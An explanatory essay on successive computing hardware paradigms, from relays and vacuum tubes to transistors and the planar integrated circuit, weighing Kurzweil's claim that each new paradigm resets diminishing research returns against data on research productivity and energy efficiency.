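# Successive computing hardware paradigms and whether each new one resets diminishing returns to research

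## The claim of successive computing paradigms and what a reset of returns would mean

Computers are built from switches, and engineers have made those switches in several different ways since the late nineteenth century. The earliest electrical calculating machines moved metal parts with electromagnets. Later machines used telephone relays, then vacuum tubes, then individual transistors, and from the 1960s integrated circuits, which carry many transistors on one piece of silicon. Over that time, the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of more than ten billion. Some writers see a general rule in this history, that when one hardware technology nears its limits, another takes over and progress continues. The rising difficulty of improving silicon chips is temporary if this rule holds, but the past successions may have been luck.

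### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, gave the best-known statement of the rule in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001): "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". He plotted the speed of 49 well-known calculators and computers, in instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He sorted them into five "paradigms": the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of wartime British codebreakers, the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952, the transistor machines of the first space launches, and the personal computer with its integrated circuits. The curve he fitted to the data rises from a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000.

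Kurzweil uses "paradigm" for any method of solving a problem. A history of hardware needs to define it more narrowly, as a way of building a computer's basic switching device, with its own physics and manufacturing method. By that definition, a change of material or device shape that keeps the same basic technology is only a sub-paradigm. The FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the chip like a fin, is a sub-paradigm of CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the silicon circuit type in nearly all processors. Some cases are still doubtful. The integrated circuit kept the physics of the transistor but changed how manufacturers made transistors, and the census machines and relay computers both relied on electromagnets moving metal. In a recent talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he starts the trend in 1939 and names four technologies, beginning with relays. The history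 therefore contains only three or four handovers, depending on how one counts the paradigms.

Kurzweil claims that each paradigm follows an S-curve, on which performance grows slowly at first, then fast, then flattens near a limit. He treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one such curve. In his account, overall growth continues because a new paradigm takes over as the old one approaches its natural limit. He says this has happened "at least four times", which covers every transition on his list. Whether real technologies follow S-curves is an empirical question.

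Kurzweil (2006) held that a new computing paradigm arrives when it is needed because the end of the old one creates research pressure for it. In his example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then transistors, which had a niche in radio, came into use in computers. In a talk published by the online magazine Edge, he put the timing slightly differently, saying that transistors were "already waiting in the wings" and that research on a successor picks up once people can see the end coming. Progress should pause if work on the successor begins only when the dominant technology has stalled, but it need not if that work begins when researchers foresee the stall. The example is also an odd one, because transistors already used in radios did not owe their existence to trouble with computers. Pressure can explain why computer makers adopted them but hardly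 why anyone invented them.

Kurzweil was less definite about what comes next. Speaking at the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he counted at least twenty technologies proposed to replace the incumbent when Moore's law breaks down. He could not say which would win, but thought that one "invariably" fits the need. It is hard to see what could refute this before Moore's law breaks down. He favoured carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon atoms, as the building blocks of three-dimensional circuits, his sixth paradigm.

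Kurzweil's expected date for that handover has changed several times. In the 2001 essay, he said Moore's law would end no later than 2019. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he gave it about twelve more years, or until about 2014. By 2006 he was citing an Intel forecast of 2022 and recalling that the first predictions had been for 2002. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he gave a date of around 2020 and reported that scientists at Intel expected the crossover to three-dimensional circuits during the 2010s. No molecular circuit of that kind had displaced silicon by 2020.

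### What a switch does, and how to compare switches

A switching device lets one signal control whether another gets through. In a relay, current in a coil pulls a metal contact shut. In a vacuum tube, the voltage on a wire grid controls whether electrons cross an evacuated bulb. In a transistor, a small voltage or current controls whether a piece of semiconductor conducts, and nothing moves except electric charge. Two switches in series pass a signal only when both are on, which gives the logical operation AND. Two in parallel pass it when either is on, which gives OR. With these two arrangements and a switch that inverts its input, a designer can build any arithmetic operation. The output of each switch must also be strong enough to operate the switches after it.

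How a factory makes the switches matters as much as their physics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares making an integrated circuit to printing. A series of light patterns falls on a thin wafer of silicon, while gases in the chamber deposit material on the surface or etch it away. This process forms all the parts of the circuit together, whereas in earlier computers someone had to wire up each part.

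Engineers compare devices by speed (how many times a device can switch per second), density (how many fit in a given area) and operations per joule, which determines how much heat a machine must shed. Buyers care most about price-performance, the computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. A device can be much faster than silicon and still have worse price-performance because nobody can pack it densely or make it cheaply.

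Kurzweil prefers price-performance because it reflects ingenuity at every level of a computer, including techniques such as pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last. That breadth is a drawback for studying paradigms, because price-performance can rise through better computer design while the underlying switches change little.

### Research productivity

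No measure of performance includes the effort that went into improving it. Research productivity does: it is the rate of improvement divided by the research effort spent on it. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write it as

research productivity = (growth rate of A) / S

where A is the quantity that researchers are trying to raise, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S is the effective number of researchers. They obtain S by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers. Returns diminish when each further doubling of A costs more research than the last.

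For chips, Bloom and colleagues treated the two-year doubling as constant from 1971 to 2014 and added up the research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Research effort rose by a factor of 18. Since growth did not speed up, research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years. Counting the relevant research more narrowly gives a fall by a factor of 8, and counting it broadly gives 26. The count includes firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild, because omitting early research would exaggerate the decline. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2020, again reported a factor of more than 18.

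The finding of diminishing returns depends heavily on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that steady exponential growth is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings a chip is some 32 million times as dense as at the start, so *Must-Read* considered it unsurprising that doubling the density once more takes 25 times as many researchers (its own figure). In absolute terms, each researcher now adds vastly more transistors than before. That is a fair point about the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues grant that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But Kurzweil promises exponential growth, so percentages are the right unit for judging his claim.

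His own mathematics carries an implication about research productivity, though he does not use the term. In the 2001 model, computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to accumulated knowledge about building computers. That knowledge grows in proportion to V multiplied by N, the money spent on computation. It follows that

(growth rate of V) = k × N

with k constant. Put research effort in place of N and this is the formula above with research productivity that never falls. When N grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and V traces what Kurzweil calls a double exponential. (His printed solution has the square of time in the exponent, which is slower than that; solving the equations directly gives the curve he describes.) He found support in the chart, where computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by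 the time he wrote.

The chip data after 1971 do not fit Kurzweil's model. If research productivity had stayed constant, an 18-fold rise in effort would have raised the growth rate 18-fold, but transistor counts kept doubling every two years. The model also has no term for a paradigm. Kurzweil describes the S-curves and handovers in prose, but his equations describe one smooth process that does not change when transistors replace tubes. He has since described the curve differently. In a Science Friday interview about his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he called the price-performance graph a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that scale means a constant growth rate, and a constant growth rate from rising research effort means that research productivity is falling.

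All of the chip data come from a single paradigm, the integrated circuit, so they cannot show what a change of paradigm does. Bloom and colleagues considered whether, across the whole US economy, the invention of new technologies makes up for diminishing returns within each one, from steam power to the semiconductor. If it did, research productivity across the economy should hold steady. They found that it had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, with one slight recovery between the 1980s and the 1990s. This counts against resets large and frequent enough to offset diminishing returns across the economy, but a single industry could still have had one.

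### Level jump, reset and slower decline

A new paradigm can help in several ways. It may bring a level jump, a one-off gain in performance that leaves research productivity unchanged. It may make progress easy again, as it was early in the old paradigm, because the new technology has its own easy, unsolved problems. Or the research effort needed for each doubling of performance may keep rising from its old level, but more slowly.

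A reset is a lasting rise in research productivity after the new paradigm takes over, such as a return to easy early progress. A level jump doesn't count. Neither does a slower decline, because research productivity keeps falling, though the slowdown can make a large difference over enough doublings.

Suppose that each doubling of performance takes 1.2 times as much research as the one before, and that the first takes one unit. The 21st then takes 1.2 to the power 20, or about 38 units. At this point a new paradigm arrives, and the industry can do 38 units of research.

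After a full reset, the first doubling again costs 1 unit, the second 1.2, the third 1.44, and so on. The first n doublings cost (1.2ⁿ − 1)/0.2 units in total, so 38 units pay for about 12 doublings. The same money would have doubled performance once in the old paradigm, but now raises it several thousandfold.

A tenfold level jump is worth 3.3 doublings, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. The industry gets these once, and the next doubling still costs 38 units. That is no trifle. Buying the same 3.3 doublings with research in the old paradigm would have taken about 160 units, not far short of the 187 that the first twenty doublings cost in total. (If difficulty depends on the performance already reached, the jump is worth less: the next doubling would then cost about 70 units.)

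If the number of units needed grew by a factor of 1.1 per doubling instead of 1.2, with no jump or reset, the next doubling would still take 38 units, and the difference would be hard to notice at first. Twenty doublings later, a doubling would take 258 units, compared with 1,470 on the old path.

| Effect of the new paradigm | Doublings for 38 units | Cost of the next doubling | Cost ten doublings after that |
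|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 38 | 237 |
| Tenfold level jump | 1, plus 3.3 free | 38 | 237 |
| Slower decline (1.1) | 1 | 38 | 99 |
| Full reset (1.2) | about 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Full reset and slower decline (1.1) | 16 to 17 | 1 | 2.6 |

The rate for real chips falls between these two. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, a period that covered 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 1.14 times as much effort as the one before. The factor is 1.10 using the narrow count of research and 1.16 using the broad one.

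A full reset should be easy to see. An industry that had been managing one doubling every two years would, on an unchanged budget, manage about twelve in the next two. That jump would break the smoothness Kurzweil stresses in his curve. A smaller jump is possible because a new paradigm usually starts behind the incumbent. If it begins a thousand times worse, it uses up its ten easiest doublings, which take 26 units in total, just catching up. The first doubling that moves the frontier then takes about 6 units, against 38 for the incumbent's next one. Research on the new paradigm may also begin with few people and little money. A smooth curve is therefore compatible with a partial reset, but equally with no reset and ever larger budgets, and performance data alone cannot be used to tell which occurred.

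### Two questions for every case

Each handover, and each challenger that failed, therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the successor arrived before the predecessor stalled. A successor arrives when it matches the incumbent on the measures that buyers paid for, which can be many years after the first working device. The predecessor stalls when its own rate of improvement drops markedly. The second question is whether research productivity rose after the handover and stayed up, which can be answered only with figures for both effort and performance from before and after the handover. Even when a successor arrives in time, each further doubling of performance can take as much research effort as it would have without the successor.

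## From relays to vacuum tubes to transistors

The first automatic calculators built from electrical switches used telephone relays and went into service around 1940. Vacuum tubes overtook them within about five years, and transistors displaced tubes in new computers around 1959. Neither change fits Kurzweil's account well. Relay computers had hardly begun to improve when tubes overtook them, and there is only weak evidence that tube computers had stalled when transistors arrived.

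### How the devices switch

A relay's coil pulls shut a contact on a hinged arm, and a spring opens it again when the current stops. The arm has to move and come to rest, so switching takes at least a millisecond, as Dooijes (1994) estimates in *Trends in computer technology*. Relays were easy to get because telephone exchanges used so many of them. According to Technics History's *Lost Generation the Relay Computers* (2017), the Bell telephone company's manufacturing arm made almost five million in 1921, and the most common type weighed a few ounces.

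A vacuum tube needs three electrodes to work as a switch, hence the name triode. A heater makes the first, the cathode, so hot that electrons escape from it, and a positive voltage on the second, the anode, draws them across the vacuum. The third is the grid between them, where a negative voltage repels the electrons and cuts off the current. Dooijes gives a switching time of a microsecond, a thousandth of the relay's. But the cathode must stay hot even when the tube is idle. This uses power, and the heater eventually burns out, like the filament of a light bulb.

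The transistors in early computers were mostly bipolar. A bipolar transistor has a thin layer of semiconductor, the base, between two layers that contain different impurities. An electrical barrier at the edge of the base normally blocks current between the outer layers. A small current into the base lowers the barrier and lets a much larger current through. Unlike a vacuum tube, the transistor needs no heater or vacuum.

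Dooijes's figure of one nanosecond for a transistor to switch applies to the integrated circuits of the 1990s, and early transistors were slower. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (Etiemble, 2022) reports that the CDC 6600, a mid-1960s supercomputer built from individual transistors, had a clock speed of 10 megahertz, or 100 nanoseconds per cycle. A signal usually has to pass through several switches in one cycle, so each switch must have taken much less than 100 nanoseconds.

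### From relays to tubes

The Computer History Museum dates Ambrose Fleming's patent on the two-electrode vacuum tube to 1904. Lee de Forest added the grid in 1906, and after 1912 Bell's engineers turned his tube into a dependable amplifier, which made coast-to-coast telephone calls possible. Nobody did arithmetic with tubes until 1939, when John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built a small electronic adder at Iowa State College.

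Part of the reason is that few people wanted an automatic calculator. *Number, Please*, a chapter of the historian Paul Ceruzzi's book *Reckoners*, describes how Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, came to build one. By the 1930s its engineers knew that relays could do arithmetic, but desk calculators already worked well and there was no reason to expect relays to be better or cheaper. Then the design of long-distance lines required multiplying complex numbers, which are pairs of ordinary numbers. Each product takes four multiplications, an addition and a subtraction, with intermediate results to write down, and Bell Labs employed five to ten women full time to do these calculations. George Stibitz, a mathematician there, saw that relays could both carry out the steps and store the intermediate results. His Complex Number Computer, with 450 relays, went into service in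 1940.

Stibitz chose relays even though his employer knew more about tubes than almost anyone. WikiChip's *relay computer* notes that relays were much cheaper. Engineers also doubted that a machine with thousands of tubes would run for long without breaking down.

The more tubes a machine has, the more often it breaks down. If tubes last 2,000 hours on average and fail independently, a radio with five tubes breaks down about every 400 hours, which is tolerable, but a radar set with 100 tubes breaks down every 20 hours. ENIAC, the electronic calculator that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, had about 18,000 tubes. On the same assumptions, one would fail about every seven minutes. The average tube would have to last 49 years to reduce that to one failure a day.

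In practice the problem was serious but manageable. ENIAC's designers ran the tubes well below their ratings, which made them last much longer. In a comment under The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s*, the blogger says such machines worked 50 to 60 per cent of the day, though he gives no source. A machine that is a thousand times faster and works half the time still does 500 times as much. Ceruzzi (1989), in *Electronics, Technology and Computer Science, 1940-1975*, notes that relays had transient faults that caused problems almost as large as those of tubes.

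Ceruzzi attributes much of the change of mind to radar. A radio of the 1930s had four or five tubes that handled smoothly varying signals. Radar sets had over a hundred, which handled separate pulses at high frequency, as the tubes in a digital computer must. During the war, employment in the American electronics industry rose from 110,000 to 560,000. Computer builders could then buy cheap mass-produced parts and hire engineers trained to use them. Most of the research that made tubes usable in computers was therefore done for other purposes, and the computer builders did not pay for it. Any estimate of research productivity for this transition depends on how much of that research it includes.

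Fast switches were also of little use without fast memory, because a tube circuit that took its instructions from paper tape spent most of its time waiting for the tape. Stored-program computers solved this by keeping their instructions in the same fast memory as their data. A draft report by the mathematician John von Neumann spread the idea from 1945. Wartime radar again supplied a part, a tube of mercury that held data as sound pulses, and four of the first five stored-program computers in the United States and Britain used it for memory. Once the stored-program design was available, tubes took little more effort to use than relays and were a thousand times faster. Ceruzzi concludes that tubes displaced relays before the two had really competed.

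Relay computers do not seem to have stalled by then. Relays themselves were mature components, invented in the 1830s and refined for decades by Bell's engineers, and their moving arms set a limit on speed that no refinement could remove. But relay computers were only a few years old. Ceruzzi puts the machines of Stibitz and of Konrad Zuse in Berlin at three to five operations a second, and the Harvard Mark I of 1944, with its 3,500 relays, at a similar speed. *Telephone Switching and the Early Bell Laboratories Computers* (1963) counts seven relay computers at Bell Labs up to 1950, and the IEEE Computer Society's *George Robert Stibitz* credits the later ones with gains in speed and reliability.

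Tube machines quickly overtook relay computers. Ceruzzi lists only 16 relay or mechanical machines completed between 1940 and 1952, whereas IBM eventually installed 5,600 units of its 604 tube calculator, introduced in 1948. Franz Alt, who worked with both kinds of machine at the US Army's proving ground at Aberdeen, recalled that relay machines had been insurance in case electronic ones failed. In London, Andrew Booth built a stored-program computer from relays to save time and money, but began replacing the relays with tubes almost as soon as he had finished.

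Telephone companies kept using relays after computer builders had switched to faster components. Technics History records that relay-controlled crossbar exchanges, which Bell first installed in New York in 1938, remained the preferred system in cities for over thirty years. An exchange that connects a call in a second or so gains little from switches that operate in microseconds.

### From tubes to transistors

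Kurzweil claims in *The Singularity* that tubes could shrink no further because a smaller one could not "still keep the vacuum". This explanation has some basis, since a smaller bulb has more wall area relative to its volume, so gas escaping from the walls spoils the vacuum sooner.

But tube makers had not reached that limit. In 1959 the American electronics company RCA announced the Nuvistor, a tube about the size of a thimble, with a metal and ceramic case instead of a glass one. It held its vacuum well enough for television tuners and measuring instruments. IBM brought out the 7090, a large transistor computer, the same year, so manufacturers were still making tubes smaller when computer builders abandoned them. Researchers have since made vacuum devices on silicon chips with gaps of less than a micrometre, so the vacuum itself does not rule out very small switches.

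Heat is a more likely explanation. A Nuvistor still needed a hot cathode, so packing thousands of them together would have concentrated their heat in a small space. ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts, or nearly 9 watts per tube. The 7090 drew 28 kilowatts for 20,000 transistors, or 1.4 watts each. (Both figures divide the power of the whole machine, including memory, by the number of switches.) Heat also shortened the life of tubes. A designer who wanted 50,000 switches in one computer would have had good reason to prefer transistors even if tubes could have shrunk further.

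The dates do not fit Kurzweil's account either. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first working transistor at Bell Labs in 1947, and Bell Labs presented it to the public as a way to make better hearing aids. The first commercial American computer with tubes, the UNIVAC I, came out in 1951. The transistor therefore existed before the tube computer industry did, so it could not have been a response to that industry's problems.

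Ceruzzi estimates that manufacturers then needed a full decade to produce transistors in quantity with characteristics uniform enough for computers. In the meantime, some machines used both tubes and transistors, including the UNIVAC II of 1957, which had 5,200 tubes and 1,200 transistors.

Transistors were also expensive. Dooijes prices the 20,000 in the IBM 7090 at $80 each, or $1.6 million in total. Two early customers paid between $2.3 million and $3 million for their installations, so transistors would have made up more than half the price. That share looks too high, and the $80 may include the circuit around each transistor. Either way, customers were not buying transistor computers to save money on parts.

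Tubes disappeared abruptly from new designs. Dooijes names the IBM 709, which had about 20,000 tubes, as the last tube machine and dates it to 1959, the same year as its transistor successor, the 7090. Older machines remained in use for some years, and WikiChip's *vacuum tube computer* puts the end of the changeover in the mid-1960s.

### Computations per kilowatt-hour

The best data on the pace of improvement come from Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*. They calculated efficiency by dividing the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. For performance they relied mainly on a benchmark by the economist William Nordhaus, whose price-performance series rises much faster from around the Second World War. For power they accepted only measured figures,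 because manufacturers' ratings can be two or three times too high. That left 76 machines from 1946 to 2009. For each period they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency and used its slope to calculate a doubling time.

Some of their machines show how large the changes were:

| Machine | Year | Switches | Power (kW) | Computations per second | Computations per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
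| ENIAC | 1946 | 17,468 tubes | 150 | 18 | 437 |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | 5,200 tubes | 127 | 190 | 5,410 |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 5,000 tubes | 75 | 6,350 | 305,000 |
| UNIVAC 1105 | 1958 | 8,200 tubes, 1,100 transistors | 160 | 4,950 | 111,000 |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 20,000 transistors | 28 | 66,500 | 8.6 million |
| IBM Stretch | 1961 | 200,000 transistors | 100 | 484,000 | 17.4 million |

Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period. It doubled every 1.35 years in the tube era, from 1946 to 1958, and every 1.18 years between 1958 and 1963, when transistors were replacing tubes. From 1963 to 1981, which Koomey and colleagues use as the discrete transistor period, it doubled every 1.55 years.

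Tube computers were therefore improving fast for most of their history. The most efficient one in the sample is the IBM 704 of 1956, and the two later tube machines are both slower and less efficient. This is weak evidence that tubes had stalled, because both later machines are UNIVACs and the sample leaves out the IBM 709. The drop may reflect one manufacturer's designs as much as the limits of tubes.

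Most of the improvement must have come from better computer design, such as stored programs and faster memory, rather than from better tubes. The IBM 704 used more power per tube than ENIAC, about 15 watts, but was some 700 times as efficient because it did over a thousand times as many computations per tube. Koomey and colleagues mention smaller tubes and lower currents, which must also have helped.

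The arrival of the transistor looks like a one-time jump in energy efficiency. Koomey and colleagues estimate that a logic circuit with discrete transistors used about a tenth as much power as one with tubes. Comparing two IBM computers gives a roughly similar figure. The 7090, which used transistors, was 28 times as efficient as the 704, a tube machine from three years earlier. If efficiency had kept doubling every 1.35 years, it would have risen nearly fivefold in that time, which leaves a factor of six for the transistor. A jump of six to ten times equals about three doublings, or about four years of progress at the tube-era rate.

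Not every transistor computer was more energy-efficient than earlier tube machines. The small IBM 1620, the least efficient new computer in the sample in 1960, did fewer computations per kilowatt-hour than the tube-based 704. The most efficient new computer that year did about 70 times as many as the 1620.

The doubling times are uncertain because the data are so scattered. The line for 1958 to 1963 is fitted to 19 machines, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its doubling time runs from seven months to more than 400 years. Only one of the 19, the UNIVAC 1105, was mainly a tube machine. Without it, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 1.56 years. The rapid progress of those years therefore largely reflects the step from one tube computer to the transistor machines that followed, which is what a level jump would produce.

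The figure for the discrete-transistor era is also flawed, because it rests on five machines, three of which (the PDP-11/20, the Cray-1 and the IBM PC) used integrated circuits. A fairer test fits the same kind of line to the 19 discrete-transistor machines from 1959 to 1965. This gives a doubling time of about two years, but the data are again so scattered that there may have been no progress at all. Koomey and colleagues were probably right that progress slowed, but a modest speed-up would also fit the data.

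If transistors had reset diminishing returns, the same research effort should have produced faster improvement. The best estimates suggest that improvement slowed instead. If the doubling time for efficiency really lengthened from 1.35 to two years, the growth rate fell by about a third, and research productivity could have risen only if research effort fell by more than that. That is hard to believe of an industry that went from a few dozen computers to thousands within a decade. However, nobody seems to have counted the researchers, and most buyers were not paying for efficiency.

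The case for a reset is stronger for the move from relays to tubes than for the move from tubes to transistors. The relay computers of 1940 to 1944 all ran at about the same speed, while tube computers became about 350 times faster between ENIAC and the IBM 704. Some of this gain came from a return to easy problems, because electronic speed made it worthwhile to rethink memory and instruction handling, which nobody had worked on for long. But research effort also rose steeply after 1945, and four years of relay machines is too short a baseline for a firm comparison.

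Computers built from discrete transistors kept getting faster well into the 1960s. IBM's Stretch was seven times as fast as the 7090, though only twice as efficient, and the CDC 6600's clock was 13 times as fast as that of the first microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971. These speeds required more and more separate parts, and someone had to connect each one. Stretch had ten times as many transistors as the 7090.

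## The planar process and the integrated circuit

By the late 1950s, the main difficulty in building a large computer was connecting the transistors. Each had three leads, so the 200,000 transistors in IBM's Stretch needed at least 600,000 connections, not counting those for resistors and other parts. Any joint could fail, so more parts meant more breakdowns, as they had with tubes. Jack Morton, a vice president of Bell Labs, called this the "tyranny of numbers". The integrated circuit removed most of the joints by printing the wiring along with the transistors. Of the paradigm changes up to that time, it is the most likely to have reset diminishing returns, although the evidence on research effort is thin.

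The US Air Force had the problem early. The B-58 bomber had twelve times as many tubes and transistors as the wartime B-17, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report by Air Force Systems Command. Complex equipment sometimes ran for only minutes between failures. Transistors were more reliable than tubes, but designers used so many more parts that the gain disappeared. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a history of the US government's role in microelectronics, adds that many of the failures occurred in the connections, and better transistors could not prevent those.

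### From the mesa transistor to the planar process

Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian company that eight scientists founded in 1957, already made transistors in batches. IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* describes how the company formed hundreds of them on one thin silicon wafer, sealed each in its own metal can and charged IBM $150 apiece. The customer then had to wire the separate transistors together.

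These were mesa transistors, in which the silicon layers formed a small plateau. The junctions, where layers with different impurities met, were exposed at the plateau's edges. Specks of dust and solder inside the can drifted onto the junctions and stopped the transistor from working. Fairchild's workers began tapping the cans with pencil erasers and throwing away any transistor that failed.

Jean Hoerni, a Swiss physicist at Fairchild, proposed to protect the junctions with silicon dioxide, the glassy layer that forms when silicon is heated in oxygen. Manufacturers already used this oxide as a stencil, but they stripped it off afterwards because they thought it dirty. Hoerni left it on. His planar process, with the wiring that his colleague Robert Noyce added, goes like this:

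1. Workers heat a polished wafer until oxide covers it. The oxide insulates the silicon and keeps impurities out.
2. They coat the oxide with a light-sensitive resin and shine light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. Chemicals remove the resin where the light fell, and then the oxide underneath. This is photolithography, and it leaves the oxide with holes in exactly the chosen places.
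3. In a furnace, boron or phosphorus atoms diffuse through the holes and change how the silicon conducts. They spread sideways as well as down, so each junction reaches the surface under the oxide, where dust cannot get at it.
4. Workers repeat these steps with further masks to form smaller regions inside the first ones.
5. They open holes for the contacts, coat the wafer with aluminium and etch the metal into lines that connect the transistors.

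Each step treats the whole wafer at once. It costs roughly the same whether the mask shows a hundred transistors or a million.

Hoerni wrote down the idea for the planar process in December 1957, but it needed four masks, and Fairchild's mask-making camera had only three lenses. He demonstrated a working transistor in March 1959. Its leakage current, the small current that flows the wrong way, was as little as 1 per cent of a mesa transistor's. At first only a few in every hundred planar transistors worked. Fairchild fixed the worst faults, such as pinholes in the oxide, and put the first planar transistor on sale in April 1960.

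### Kilby, Noyce and the wires

Hoerni was trying to make a better transistor, and Noyce saw that the oxide could also carry wires. In January 1959 he described laying metal strips over it from one device to the next, so that the factory would make the connections along with the devices. He put extra junctions between neighbouring devices to stop current leaking through the silicon. A junction passes current in only one direction, so two facing opposite ways block it in both.

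Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had demonstrated a complete circuit on a single bar of germanium a few months earlier, in September 1958. He saw that resistors and capacitors, which manufacturers made from other materials, could be made of semiconductor too. But he connected the circuit's parts with fine "flying wires", which did not solve the wiring problem. The Chip Letter's *The Invention of the Integrated Circuit* points out that attaching wires by hand would also have limited how small the transistors could get.

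A group under Jay Last, another of Fairchild's founders, spent about 18 months turning Noyce's scheme into a product, which went on sale in March 1961. Texas Instruments followed more than six months later, after licensing the planar process from Fairchild. The Computer History Museum treats Kilby and Noyce as co-inventors of the integrated circuit. Of the two, only Kilby received the Nobel Prize, in 2000, because Noyce had died in 1990. Hoerni's planar process is the part of the invention that engineers went on improving, though he is less famous than either man.

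### Micromodules and other rivals

Geoffrey Dummer of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment had already imagined a circuit without wires in 1952, describing it as "electronics equipment in a solid block." By the late 1950s, each of the American armed services was paying for its own version of miniature electronics.

The Navy's Tinkertoy project came first and cost about $5 million between 1950 and 1953. Machines stacked small plates carrying the parts of a circuit, joined them with upright wires and put a vacuum tube on top. The method worked, but cheaper transistors had made it obsolete by the time the project was finished. The Army's micromodules applied the same idea to transistors. Slomovic puts their cost at $26 million from 1957 to 1963, most of it spent at the electronics company RCA. Micromodules were more reliable than ordinary transistor circuits and suited to automatic assembly,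 but each was still made of separate parts with a joint at every lead.

Thin-film circuits, which both the Army and the Navy supported, came closer. Manufacturers deposited resistors, capacitors and the lines between them as films on an inert base. Nobody had a good way to deposit a transistor, so manufacturers had to make each one separately and attach it.

In 1959 the Air Force began a more radical programme with Westinghouse, called "molecular electronics". It aimed to eliminate circuit components altogether by making a block of material perform a whole function, such as amplification, without containing anything that corresponded to individual components. But designers could not simply translate a circuit diagram into such a block, whereas an integrated circuit kept the familiar transistors and resistors and changed only how they were made.

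Air Force Systems Command overstates the Air Force's role when it presents the integrated circuit as a product of its own foresight. Kilby built his first circuits without government money, and Slomovic observes that the integrated circuit fitted none of the military programmes. But the Air Force recognised the invention's value when Texas Instruments presented it, and awarded the company a $1.15 million contract to develop circuits in silicon.

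Silicon integrated circuits incorporated techniques from some of the competing approaches. Gordon Moore, then Fairchild's research director, wrote in 1965 that the approaches had borrowed from one another, and that makers of silicon circuits were already laying thin-film resistors on top of the circuits. Micromodules had less to contribute because, although a factory could assemble them faster, it still had to handle every part, so doubling the number of parts roughly doubled the work.

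### Military and space buyers

The first chips were slow, replaced only a few parts each, and sold for many times the price of the transistors they replaced. Many cost more than $100, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). Computer makers were unimpressed, and IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against using them in its System/360 computers.

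In missiles and spacecraft, a chip that saved enough weight was worth almost any price. In 1962 the Air Force wanted a longer-range version of its Minuteman missile that could carry the same payload. It chose to make the guidance electronics lighter rather than develop a new engine at great expense. Texas Instruments had already built a demonstration computer in which 587 chips replaced 8,500 separate parts.

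NASA made the same choice for the computer that guided Apollo to the Moon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, each Apollo computer used about 4,000 chips, and the programme bought 200,000 at $20 to $30 each. That comes to between $4 million and $6 million. RadioLocman's *No Electronics, No Moon Landing* cites a chart in which Fairchild's price to the project fell from $120 to $10 between December 1961 and October 1962. The two sets of prices don't quite agree, but early buyers evidently paid much more than later ones.

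The History of Computer Communications website reproduces figures for the whole American market:

| Year | Shipments of integrated circuits ($ million) | Share bought by the US government |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

Electronics World gives a lower military share for 1964, about 65 per cent, perhaps because it leaves out civilian agencies such as NASA. By either figure, the government paid for most of the early production. By 1965 a manufacturer could buy a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, for a dollar. Private firms might have reached that price without missile orders, though other buyers seem unlikely to have paid $100 each for the early chips.

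### Moore's cost argument

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained why the price should keep falling. A chip needs one package and one set of outside connections however many components it holds, so adding components spreads those costs over more of them. But each added component also raises the chance of a fault, and one fault can ruin the chip. The cost per component therefore falls until the added losses from rejected chips outweigh the added savings, and then it rises.

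A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose a chip costs C dollars to make, whether or not it works, and holds n components, each with a chance q of a fatal fault. All n are sound with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is the yield, the share of chips that work. Then

cost per working component = C / (n × (1 − q)ⁿ)

With C set at $1, the table compares a process that spoils 2 per cent of components with a later one that spoils 0.1 per cent.

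| Components per chip | Yield at 2% faults | Cost per component | Yield at 0.1% faults | Cost per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 12.2 cents | 99% | 10.1 cents |
| 50 | 36% | 5.5 cents | 95% | 2.1 cents |
| 100 | 13% | 7.5 cents | 90% | 1.1 cents |
| 200 | 1.8% | 28 cents | 82% | 0.6 cents |
| 1,000 | almost nil | about $590,000 | 37% | 0.27 cents |

With the early process, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 50 components. With the later process, it is lowest at about 1,000 and rises beyond that, to 0.37 cents at 2,000. In general the minimum lies near n = 1/q, where the yield is about 37 per cent, so each halving of the fault rate doubles the best number of components and halves the cost of each. A ten-component chip hardly gets any cheaper, so manufacturers have to build more complicated chips to get the savings.

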